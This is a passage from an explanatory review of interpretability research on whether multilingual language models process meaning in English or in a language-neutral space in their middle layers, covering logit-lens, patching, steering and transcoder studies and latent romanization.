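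Their steering experiments have a similar limit. They built a steering vector from the difference between ROT-13 sentences and their English translations, and when they added it to Llama 3.1 8B, the model sometimes replied in Welsh, Swahili or Somali. The researchers take this as a sign of structure shared between ciphers and less common languages, but the vector may just push the model away from English. Vectors for shifts of 7 and 21 places weren't specific to those shifts either, since on prompts about ciphers they made the smaller Llama model write mostly in ROT-13.

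No published study appears to have tested the main question directly by encoding ordinary sentences in base64, ROT-13 or Morse, giving them to a general language model, and comparing the hidden states with those of the plain versions at every layer. Such a study would need a baseline that includes different sentences in the same code, since any two base64 texts probably resemble each other just by being base64. It would also need patching to find out whether the model used any resemblance.

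Small open-weight models are the easiest to examine, but they can barely decode encoded text. Outside researchers can't inspect the hidden states of Claude or GPT-5. A large open-weight model would be better to study if it could answer encoded questions without first writing out the decoded text.

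## English words in the middle layers when the text is not English

When a small Llama model wrote "water" in leetspeak, the logit lens showed the English word several layers before the coded characters. English can also appear first when a model translates between two non-English languages, as Wendler and colleagues reported for Llama-2 in 2024. Before then, journalists had claimed that such systems think in English and translate at the last moment, but nobody had tested the idea.

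Llama-2 suited the question because 89.7% of its training data was English. Only 0.17% was German and 0.13% Chinese, but in a corpus of two trillion tokens, that came to 3.4 billion German and 2.6 billion Chinese tokens, enough for the model to learn something of both languages.

### From "fleur" to 花

The logit lens returns tokens, many of which appear in more than one language. "An", for example, is common in English, French and German text. The researchers therefore needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. Chinese worked best because they found 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2 and have single-token English translations. They measured the probability of each language at a given layer as the probability the lens gave to that language's word.

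They used three tasks:

- In the translation task, the prompt lists four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word without one.
- In the repetition task, the prompt shows four Chinese words, each written twice, and the model has to repeat a fifth.
- In the cloze task, a Chinese sentence describes something whose name is missing, such as a thing that people give as a gift and find in gardens.

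German, French and Russian words often take several tokens. For these languages, the researchers added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word, and left out words such as "photographier" that begin like their English equivalents.

The "fleur" prompt contains no English, yet at its final quotation mark the lens returned "flower" in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B and 花 only at the end of the network.

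The average probabilities over all prompts followed the same pattern in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle layers and then declined. The Chinese word's probability rose slowly, overtook the English word's, and jumped in the last five layers. Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer, showed the same pattern.

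When the models repeated German, French or Russian words, the English equivalents still appeared first, even though repetition requires no translation. Only Chinese words appeared as early as their English equivalents. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization explains the difference, because all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. Their test on Estonian counts against this explanation. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, but when Llama-2-7B repeated them, Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese had done.

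### Three phases and token energy

To measure how much of a hidden state the lens can detect, Wendler and colleagues defined a quantity they call token energy, E:

E(h)² = [average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens] / [average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of tokens]

Here u and u′ are token vectors from the unembedding matrix. The token energy E is 100% when a state lies as close to the token vectors as those vectors typically lie to one another. In the toy model used earlier to explain the lens, the state (3, 0.5, 0) has an energy of about 90%. Raising the third coordinate, which the lens can't detect, to 13 lowers the energy to about 20%.

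In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, the translation task produced three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's output | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability across tokens. An even spread over about 16,000 of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens gives an entropy of 14 bits, while an even spread over two to four tokens gives 1 to 2 bits.

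Wendler and colleagues think the first phase builds up a representation of the input, for instance by joining word fragments. In the second phase, the state represents a concept in a "concept space" shared by all languages. The model saw so much English in training that English words lie closer to that concept than Chinese ones do, so the lens ranks "flower" first. The third phase turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards information that the next token doesn't need. On this account, English is a pivot only in that the model's concepts are biased towards English, and the model doesn't first choose an English word and then translate it.

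Token energy gives this reading some support. It stayed flat for another 30 layers after English took over at layer 41, and rose only when Chinese took over. If the middle layers had represented the word "flower", the state should have moved closer to the token vectors at layer 41. The contrast is modest, however, since energy reaches only 30% even in the last layers. Low energy also doesn't show what the rest of the state contains. Wendler and colleagues suppose that it includes the context and the target language, but they acknowledge that they understand little of this space's structure.

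The experiment covers only single common words in highly regular prompts, and it examines only the position from which the model is about to write. It shows that an English equivalent becomes readable before the answer does, but testing whether later layers depend on anything specifically English requires patching.

### Content words and function words

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the logit lens to longer text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, which is closer to how people use models than single-word prompts are. They had each of four models generate 720 sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in the lens's output.

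When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water" before the model wrote "eau", "lake" before "lac" and "sun" before "soleil". It showed no English equivalent for "du" or "le". More generally, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya-23-35B, function words such as prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did.

That could mean that a model chooses the content of a sentence in an English-leaning space and handles the grammar directly in the target language. The measurement may also contribute, because function words often have no single English equivalent. The French "du" can correspond to "of the", "some" or nothing, so a search for its English counterpart will probably fail however the model processes it. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch, cause the opposite error, because they count as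 English even if the model worked only in Dutch. Schut and colleagues report these words separately.

The share of words that appeared in English first varied between models. For Mandarin text, it was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya's developers trained it for 23 languages, while Gemma was officially an English model. The language mix can't explain all of this variation, because Mixtral and Llama both had French and German among their main training languages and still differed. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on English.

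They also tested whether steering vectors made from English could change text in another language. They made each topic vector by subtracting the hidden state for one word or set of sentences from the state for another, such as "hate" from "love". A second vector pushed the output towards the desired language. They counted an attempt as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and remained coherent. Topic vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those made from sentences in the output language.

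Schut and colleagues argue that if the models had a truly universal concept space, steering vectors from every language should work about equally well. They conclude that the models choose meanings in a space close to English, which is a stronger claim than that of Wendler and colleagues. But the steering results also fit a shared concept space. Models have learned far more from English, so an English vector may be a more accurate estimate of a topic that all languages share.

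A further experiment favours sharing. The researchers took the state for "the capital of Canada" in English and the state for the same phrase in Dutch, and mixed them in varying proportions:

mixed state = α · h(Dutch) + (1 − α) · h(English)

For mixtures like this, accuracy generally stayed between the levels for each language alone, while the language of the answer changed. The fact therefore seems to have much the same representation in both languages. English had an advantage here too, as models were more likely to answer in it.

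### Japanese as a second pivot

If English words appear in the middle layers because English dominated the training data, a different mix should produce different words. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this with three models of 13 billion parameters:

| Model | Training data | Words in the middle layers during Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
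| Swallow | Llama-2, then 100 billion more tokens, 90% of them Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese from the start | Mainly Japanese |

Japanese words often take several tokens. The researchers therefore fed the correct tokens in one at a time and multiplied the probabilities that the lens gave at a particular layer:

P(word) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying token probabilities lowers the scores of words that take more tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token word scores 0.125 and a one-token word scores 0.5. Llama-2's vocabulary lacks many Japanese characters, so its tokenizer splits them into bytes. This may partly explain the model's low scores for Japanese.

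That explanation can't account for the results in languages that neither Japanese-trained model had learned well. When LLM-jp filled in missing words in Chinese sentences, Japanese words were more probable than English ones in the middle layers, while English words were more probable for French sentences. The more probable language was thus whichever of LLM-jp's two main languages was closer to the target. In Swallow, both languages appeared, and English was generally more probable.

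Japanese is an unusual pivot for Chinese, though. The researchers chose words that the two languages write differently, but the difference can be small. "Music" is 音楽 in Japanese and 音乐 in Chinese, with the same first character. Converting one to the other takes a much smaller change than converting "flower" to 花.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at what changes between the pivot and the output. For 30 pairs of English and Japanese words in Swallow, they subtracted the state at layer 26, where English usually ranked first, from the state at the last layer, and averaged the differences. Adding this average vector to a layer-26 state changed the lens's top tokens from English to Japanese. A few of the vector's 5,120 numbers accounted for most of the change. This suggests that a word's language is partly separable from its meaning, at least for common words in this model.

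*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, added models for Chinese, French and Arabic. Most models that started out English-centred still relied mainly on English in their middle layers, even though 75 to 100% of their additional training data was in the new language. Models trained on a balanced mix of languages from the start mostly used their specialised language. Of these, the French model Lucie-7B sometimes gave English a higher probability than French, but some of the English test words also exist in French.

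When translating, the balanced models often passed through two pivot languages, first one close to the source language and then one close to the target, before reaching the target itself. Zhong and colleagues call this a "probabilistic cascade".

### When the pivot changes the answer

A detour through English words can change the content as well as the wording. In the 2024 version, Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese for the month in which the Japanese school year starts, which is April. In Llama-2's middle layers, the lens showed "nine", for September, when American schools usually start, and April appeared only in the late layers. The wrong answer appeared at only one layer in Swallow and at none in LLM-jp.

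The later version used 49 questions about "our country", such as its highest mountain or official language. When Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-2 in Japanese for the official language of "our country", it answered "English". Across the questions, Llama-2 favoured American answers from its middle layers until near the final layers, while the Japanese-trained models favoured Japanese answers from an earlier layer. When the prompts were in English, all three models leaned towards American answers.

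These results show that the early guesses can be wrong in substance and that later layers don't always correct them. They don't show that English words caused the errors, because mostly English training text also contains more about American schools than Japanese ones, which would favour September even in a completely language-neutral concept space. There were also only 49 questions, and "our country" doesn't strictly specify a country.

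### More evenly multilingual models

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 with Llama-3.1-8B and a Chinese-adapted Llama-2 on 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. When Aya translated from English into Chinese, Japanese words gained probability in layers 20 to 27, but English remained the strongest language. In Llama-3.1, few languages other than English appeared before the final layers. In the Chinese-adapted model, Chinese was strongest through most of the network.

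The example has two weaknesses. English was the source language, so it could appear in the middle layers without serving as a pivot. Some of the Japanese signal may also come from tokens that Japanese and Chinese share, an overlap that Trinley and colleagues tried to minimise but don't rule out. Their comparison across all 54 tasks is more informative. The output language affected which words appeared in the middle layers more than the input language did, as expected at a position where the model is preparing its output.

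Bayazit and colleagues avoided the first weakness by translating only between nine languages other than English. They applied the lens to Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. English equivalents stayed fairly probable across the layers of Llama-2, but were less probable in Aya and least probable in Apertus, where the target language also became dominant at an earlier layer. Other probes detect less English in the same hidden states, but the ranking of the models fits the explanation based on training data.

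Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning to strengthen the lean toward English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than the text used in earlier training, but it made little systematic difference. This matters because many of these experiments use base models, while most people use instruction-tuned ones.

The form of the training data may matter as well as the mix of languages. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes models for Southeast Asian languages, including one whose additional training used only parallel data, meaning texts paired with their translations. At checkpoints throughout training, both this model and one trained on broader multilingual data went through an English phase around layer 24 when they filled in missing Chinese words. English was generally more probable in the parallel-data model.

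Qian and Scherrer repeated their patching experiments on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B (2026), and the signal to write English again came one layer before the content. This signal took effect 41 to 56% of the way through the network, depending on the model. Signals that distinguish closely related target languages had no effect until 71 to 88%. The largest of these models has 9 billion parameters, so the depths may differ in much larger ones.

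### Reasoning models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some switch to English to do so. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that tool-using agents translate tasks into English and plan in it, and that instructing them to reason in the task's own language worked less than 1% of the time. This finding describes the text the agents write, and their hidden states could follow a different pattern.

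There is less evidence about those states. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen-3 and two models adapted to Japanese, and found that Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than the other two did. But the clearest comparison used exam questions written in English, so it reveals little about how the models process Japanese questions.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, asked whether models work out answers internally before writing them down, and whether they do so in the same way in every language. They tested three models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The main test set was 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The researchers made each model reason in the language of the problem, cut the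 reasoning off at various points and required an immediate answer.

A correct answer after a cut is only interesting if the visible reasoning doesn't already contain it. Their score therefore discounts such cases:

latent reasoning score = ∫ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Here r is the fraction of the reasoning the model keeps, a(r) is its accuracy at that fraction, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that already appear in the visible text. If a model got 60% of problems right at some value of r and a quarter of those answers were already visible, that value would contribute 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

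The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German and 0.47 in Japanese, but only 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems, it scored 0.06 or less in every language, so early answers are mostly limited to easy problems. Some of these answers are memorized. When the researchers changed one number in problems that the model had solved with no written reasoning, it still produced the old answer in 27 to 47% of cases, depending on the language. These figures are slightly too high because about a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged.

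The researchers then used the logit lens to track how highly the correct answer ranked at each layer. Within each model, the curves were very similar in all 11 languages, even where accuracy differed, so the layers seem to play similar roles whatever the language. But every answer was a number written with the same digits in every language, so the curves can't show whether English words appear in the middle layers.

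The evidence for an English-centred course is instead cosine similarity. At the end of each shortened piece of reasoning, hidden states for German, French, Chinese and other widely used languages were closer to the English states than those for Swahili or Telugu. The German states were almost as close to English when the model got the problem wrong as when it got it right, so a shared correct answer doesn't explain the similarity. For Thai, the similarity to English was higher when the answer was correct.

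Liu and colleagues interpret this as convergence on an English pathway, but their comparison doesn't show that English in particular is the centre. They compare each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to all the other languages, including those the models handle worst. German could be closer to English than to the other languages on average simply because the models represent all well-learned languages similarly. Repeating the comparison with French or Chinese in place of English would help separate the two explanations by showing whether the other languages cluster around that language just as closely.

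## Is the shared state English or language-neutral

When a Llama model translates "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens shows "flower" in the middle layers. At least three mechanisms could produce that result, and altering the hidden state should have different effects under each.

| Reading | What the middle layers hold | Prediction when the state is altered |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | English words or an equivalent, which the last layers translate | Meaning and English arrive together, and removing the English damages answers in every language |
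| Neutral concepts with an English lean | A code for meaning that all languages share, but which lies closer to English words than to others | Meaning and output language can change separately |
| Measuring artefact | Something that the tool reports as English | Tools disagree about the language, and altering the apparent English has little effect |

In the toy model used earlier to explain the lens, the state (3, 0.5) fits the language-neutral reading because it is mostly meaning with a slight lean towards English. The lens can't show whether a real state has the same structure, so most of the evidence below comes from experiments that change states.

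### Changing the language without changing the concept

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) patched hidden states between pairs of translation prompts. In one pair, Llama-2-7B had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Each prompt began with five worked examples. They copied the state at the last token of the German prompt into the same layer of the French one, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 such pairs.

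| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer | What the copy changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) | The output language |
| 17–31 | libro ("book" in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

The copied state came from a prompt with no mention of lemons, so to write "limone" the model must have retrieved the concept after the copy, through attention to the French word. At layers 12 to 16, the last position already held the output language but not yet the concept.

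To change the concept but keep the language, the researchers instead copied states at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. The model then wrote "book" in Chinese if the copying began at layer 15 or earlier. If it began later, the concept "lemon" had already reached the last position.

The stage at which the model wrote "limone" was less pronounced in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, so these models probably determine the language and the concept closer together. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study by Fierro and colleagues in which models recalling facts determined the two in the opposite order.

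### Averaging a concept over several languages

A model could pass these tests without any shared concepts. It might hold "book" in a German form and have separate machinery for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over five source languages and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

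average state = z(book) + average of z(German), z(Dutch), z(Chinese), z(Spanish), z(Russian)

Averaging a concept's representations across five languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language-specific parts if the languages share one representation of it. If each language represents the concept differently, the average mixes five representations, which should disrupt translation from French to Chinese.

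Averaging states across languages worked better than using the state from a single language. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and the more multilingual Aya-23-8B. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different worked examples brought no such gain, so the improvement doesn't come merely from smoothing out differences between prompts. They compare the effect to a majority vote. For example, the German "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, but the Spanish "castillo" can't mean a lock.

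The test has two weaknesses. One of the five source languages was Chinese, so the average already contained a state for the correct answer. The average might also produce the correct word even if each language has its own code, as long as later layers can use each code at a fifth of its strength and all five make the same Chinese word more likely.

Another experiment avoids the problem with the Chinese source. The researchers inserted averaged states into a prompt asking for dictionary definitions, and used no English source words when generating English definitions. The generated definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those from ordinary prompting, or closer, as measured by a sentence-similarity model.

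This is good evidence that concepts are shared, at least for words that are easy to picture. The experiment didn't include words with no close equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Averaging also can't show whether the shared state is English or language-neutral, because if Llama-2 translated all five source words into the English "book", their average would still be "book".

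### Steering other kinds of text with English words

Neuroscientists have proposed that the human brain has a semantic hub, a region that combines information from sight, hearing and language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models have something similar. Under this hypothesis, a text's state should be closer to its translation's state than to an unrelated text's. It should also lie near words of the model's dominant training language, whatever language the text is in.

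In tests on 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs, all four models represented translations more similarly than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. As expected, the language that the models' internal states favoured differed between models. On Chinese Wikipedia text, Llama-3's states favoured the English translation of the next token from about layer 17 to layer 31. The states of Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, favoured Chinese even on English text.

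BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, showed no clear lean toward any language. The tokens nearest to its middle-layer states were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning, yet its states for translations of the same sentence were still more similar than its states for unrelated sentences. This is some evidence against the translation reading, because BLOOM seems to have a shared state without a language to translate into, although the lens may have failed to detect one.

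To shift the sentiment of the model's output, the researchers then took the difference between Llama-3's middle-layer states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. This worked about as well as using word pairs in the language of the text, usually with little loss of fluency. Schut and colleagues had found that English vectors worked better in their steering experiments, so the size of any advantage for English may depend on the vectors and the task.

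English words also affected arithmetic and code:

- Given "4=1+", a model normally writes 3. Wu and colleagues added a vector for "two" minus "three", taken from sentences that spell out sums in English. At the best strength, the model wrote "2+1" instead in over 90% of cases.
- In Python, "range" can take one argument, the end of a sequence, or two, the start and the end. Adding a vector for "start" minus "end" made Llama-2 write the two-argument version in up to 67% of 159 cases.

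Wu and colleagues take the extra "+1" as a sign that the vector changed the model's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model had already written "4=1+2" and added "+1" to make the sum correct. The results do show that directions taken from English have the corresponding effect in other kinds of text, but we would expect that whether the shared state is English or language-neutral.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

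*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced a multilingual computation in more detail. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs with 30 million sparse features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. They used it to graph which features influence which, then tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

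| Features replaced | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Antonym" with "synonym" | Last token, middle layers | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| The size meaning of "small" with the heat meaning of "hot" | The word "small", early layers | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Features that detect the prompt's language with those for another language | Last token, first few layers | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

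The researchers took the synonym and heat features from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. The task, the word and the output language can therefore change separately, as we would expect if the shared state were language-neutral.

The synonym features needed six times their natural strength, so the experiment was less like the model's normal operation. Still, the edit began to work at about four times the natural strength in all three languages, as expected if the languages share the same step.

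English still had a special role. The shared features for "say large" often had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages, which depended more on additional features for saying a particular word in a particular language. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation "in which English is the default output". On this account, the preference for English arises when the model turns a concept into a word, and the concept itself needn't be English.

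Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The models may therefore share more features across languages than they use in the same way. The researchers also selected their examples, and they report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method doesn't explain how attention carries out the step from "small" to "large".

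A broader test used paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair of languages, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in at least one. Relative to a baseline of unrelated paragraphs, overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

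### An English signal without content

If a model translates its input into English, the English in its middle layers should carry the meaning of that particular input. The most direct test is the patching experiment on Gemma-3-4B described earlier, in which Qian and Scherrer copied states from good translation runs into bad ones, using four kinds of donor.

For six pairs in which the good run translated into English and the bad run into another language, the copied states raised the chrF++ score against the correct English translation by these amounts:

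| Donor | What it contains | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | The state from a good run on the same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | The state from a good run on another sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | The average state over all good runs | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | The average good state minus the average bad state, added to the existing state | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, no donor had much effect. The matched and shuffled donors showed that the English signal at layer 16 doesn't depend on the sentence. The mean difference shows that one direction for all sentences in a pair is enough to switch the output to English.

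The content must arrive separately from the language, and seven pairs in which both runs wrote in the same language isolate its effect. A copied state can't change the language in these pairs, so any improvement has to come from the content. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.8 points, while a donor from another sentence lowered it by 2.4 points because the wrong sentence's content now reached the output.

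In the reading-comprehension test described earlier, content also began to transfer at layer 17. The share of patched runs that gave the same answer as the good run rose from 0.30 at layer 16 to 0.80 at layer 17. The model answered with one of four letters, so the patch may have transferred the choice of letter and not the meaning of the passage. That choice still depends on the question, unlike the signal to write English.

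Qian and Scherrer also used a sparse autoencoder to remove the features specific to each sentence from the matched donor. This raised the score of the English output by 4.6 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.6 points at layer 17 and by 18.5 at layer 28. At the layers where they compared the two, removing the same amount from randomly chosen features did more damage.

When the good run wrote in a specific language other than English, the output generally switched to that language later still, at layers 22 to 24. Even at the best layer, copying changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in only 44% of cases, and from Ukrainian to Russian in 8%. These shares may understate the effect, because the patch covered only the step that produced the first token. Every later step ran normally, with the original language still named in the prompt.

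The order was the same in the two other models mentioned earlier, though the layers differed:

| Model | Number of layers | English signal | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the English signal built up gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor still had a small advantage at layer 13 (0.7 points out of 46.6). The two stages are less distinct in that model.

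Qian and Scherrer call the early signal a default, which the patching results don't quite establish. The English donors came from prompts that asked for English, so they show that a state can carry a general instruction to write English, but not that this instruction is present when the prompt asks for Norwegian. To check for it there, the researchers applied the logit lens to unaltered runs translating English into Norwegian Nynorsk. The probability of English function words, such as articles, rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22 and fell to 3% by layer 33.

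However, English was the source language in those runs, so the words may come partly from the prompt. The researchers also describe the early signal as a default for English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, so it may not be unique to English. This could explain why Dumas and colleagues saw Italian take effect as early as layer 12 in Llama-2.

The experiments rule out the simplest version of the translation reading, in which the early English signal is itself the translated sentence. They don't show whether the content, when it arrives, is language-neutral or closer to English than to other languages.

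### Three tools, three answers

If the apparent English is an artefact of the tool used to read the state, different tools should show different languages in the same state. Bayazit and colleagues tested this by comparing the raw logit lens and the tuned lens with a third method that doesn't use the output vocabulary.

The third method is a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the hidden states at each layer as a set of overlapping clusters. The researchers fitted one cluster per language to states from texts in that language. For a new state h, the model gives the probability of each language ℓ. If all languages are equally likely beforehand, this is

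q(ℓ) = p(h | ℓ) / Σ p(h | k), summed over all candidate languages k

Here p(h | ℓ) is how probable the state h is in the cluster for language ℓ. A state in the middle of the French cluster gets a high probability for French, even if no French word can be read from it.

The main comparison used 882 questions in ten non-English languages. The lenses require a known answer, which open-ended questions don't have, so the researchers generated short continuations from the middle layers and used a separate program to identify the language of each.

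The raw lens assigned much more probability to English than the tuned lens and the clusters, which favoured the language of the question. The gap was especially clear in Llama-3.1 between 50% and 75% of its depth, where the raw lens still showed a lot of English and the clusters mostly indicated the question's language. In Apertus, the most multilingual model, both the lens and the clusters showed little English, but the clusters sometimes favoured a third language.

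The clusters and the raw lens seldom agreed on the dominant language at any stage of OLMo-2's or Apertus's training. The disagreement also spanned subjects, and changing the subject of the questions made much less difference than changing the model or the method.

These results can all be true of the same state. Midway through processing a French question, the state may lie in a region that French texts usually occupy and still most resemble an English token. The cluster method picks up any difference between French and other input, possibly including script and tokenization, while both lenses depend on the output vocabulary. None of the three methods directly measures whether the model computes in a particular language.

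Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for choosing between the methods, since a model's internal language can only be inferred. They can document that the methods disagree but can't determine which one, if any, best reflects the computation. They also didn't alter the states, and their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Which readings survive

The translation reading fails as a general account of multilingual models, because a shared state can form without English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. They also trained one on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. For each feature f, they measured how evenly its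 activity was spread across languages:

H(f) = −Σ p(ℓ) log p(ℓ)

Here p(ℓ) is language ℓ's share of the texts in which the feature is active. The score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and highest for one equally active in all languages. The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell near the output, whatever the share of English. In the model without English, it peaked at layers 5 and 6.

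Harrasse and colleagues' result shows that the pattern doesn't depend on English, though the training mix affected how far it leaned toward English. As the share of English rose, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones grew from 77% to 84%. Their conclusion that the shared space is a property of the architecture seems too strong, since their 4-layer models didn't show the pattern and the main models are tiny by current standards. A high score also doesn't establish shared meaning, because a feature for full stops could be active in every language.

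A weaker form of the translation reading remains possible for models trained mostly on English. Their shared code could have formed around English, so that a French sentence passes through states much like those of its English translation without ever becoming English words. This version differs from the neutral reading only in degree. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) gives one reason to prefer the neutral reading. When the study patched individual attention heads in Aya-Expanse and Llama, English seemed to shift the output less than other languages did, and to be shifted less by them. The study suggests that English may represent meaning "in a more neutral way". This interpretation is tentative, and English was a powerful signal when Qian and Scherrer copied whole states.

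Any claim that a middle layer is mostly English, and any percentage given for it, depends on the tool used to measure it. But an artefact of the lens can't explain why changing internal features alters the output language without changing the concept, or why English words can steer Spanish text.

The interventions best fit a shared state that is language-neutral but leans toward English, provided the lean isn't taken to mean that the concept itself is an English word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku the lean appears in the connections from shared concepts to words, and in Gemma it appears as a signal to write English that is separate from the content. A more decisive test would remove the English-leaning direction from the middle layers while a model translates from French into Chinese. If the Chinese stayed accurate, the lean would be a by-product of the shared code; otherwise, the model would need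 it to translate.

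## Romanized text and native scripts

Romanized text is a good test of how much a model's hidden states depend on the way a text is written. Writing a Hindi sentence in Latin letters keeps the same words in the same order and changes only the script, and with it the tokens. Translating the sentence would also change its vocabulary and grammar, so a difference between the hidden states could come from any of these changes.

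Serbian is the simplest case because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, with fixed rules for converting one into the other. Most romanization is less regular. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of research on converting text between scripts, points out that different words can share a romanized spelling and that one word can have several. Chinese loses the most information when romanized, because its characters carry meaning that a phonetic spelling drops.

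Latin letters can appear in romanized text that a user types, or as fragments inside the network while the model prepares to write in another script. The two cases need separate evidence, since a model could form Latin fragments internally before writing Hindi and still be poor at reading romanized Hindi.

### Latin fragments on the way to native script

When Llama-2-7B translates the French "porte" ("door") into Hindi, the logit lens shows pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters. Pieces such as "aza" and "w" appear on and off between layers 20 and 29, before the Devanagari characters used to write Hindi appear. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) named this latent romanization in *RomanLens*.

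They looked for it in Gemma-2, Llama-2 and Mistral models, using translation, repetition and fill-in-the-blank tasks. For each token of the answer, they searched the last ten layers for pieces of the romanized word. A layer counted as showing romanization if the lens gave any such piece a probability above 0.1. They then calculated, for each layer ℓ,

latent fraction(ℓ) = average over words of (tokens where layer ℓ shows a romanized piece / all tokens in the word)

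A four-token word with one match contributes 0.25. To avoid mistaking English for romanized Hindi, the researchers dropped words whose possible pieces overlapped with those of the English translation. This rule excludes "rassi" ("rope") because both words begin with "r".

The rates were low. These are the ranges for translation from English by the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

| Target language | First token of the word | Last token of the word |
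|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian | 0 to 1% in most languages | 0 to 20% in most languages |
| Chinese | No latent romanization | No latent romanization |

Even at the last token, a given layer usually showed no Latin piece above the threshold. The researchers also found individual examples in Greek, Ukrainian, Arabic, Amharic and Hebrew.

Saji and colleagues think the rate rises within a word because the model has to select the word at the first token, while the last token is largely determined by then, so its prediction can settle earlier. They suggest that Chinese is an exception because of its writing system and its large share of training data. The number of tokens may also matter, since common Chinese words are often a single token and so have no later tokens where fragments could appear. Fragments were rare at the first token in the other languages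 too.

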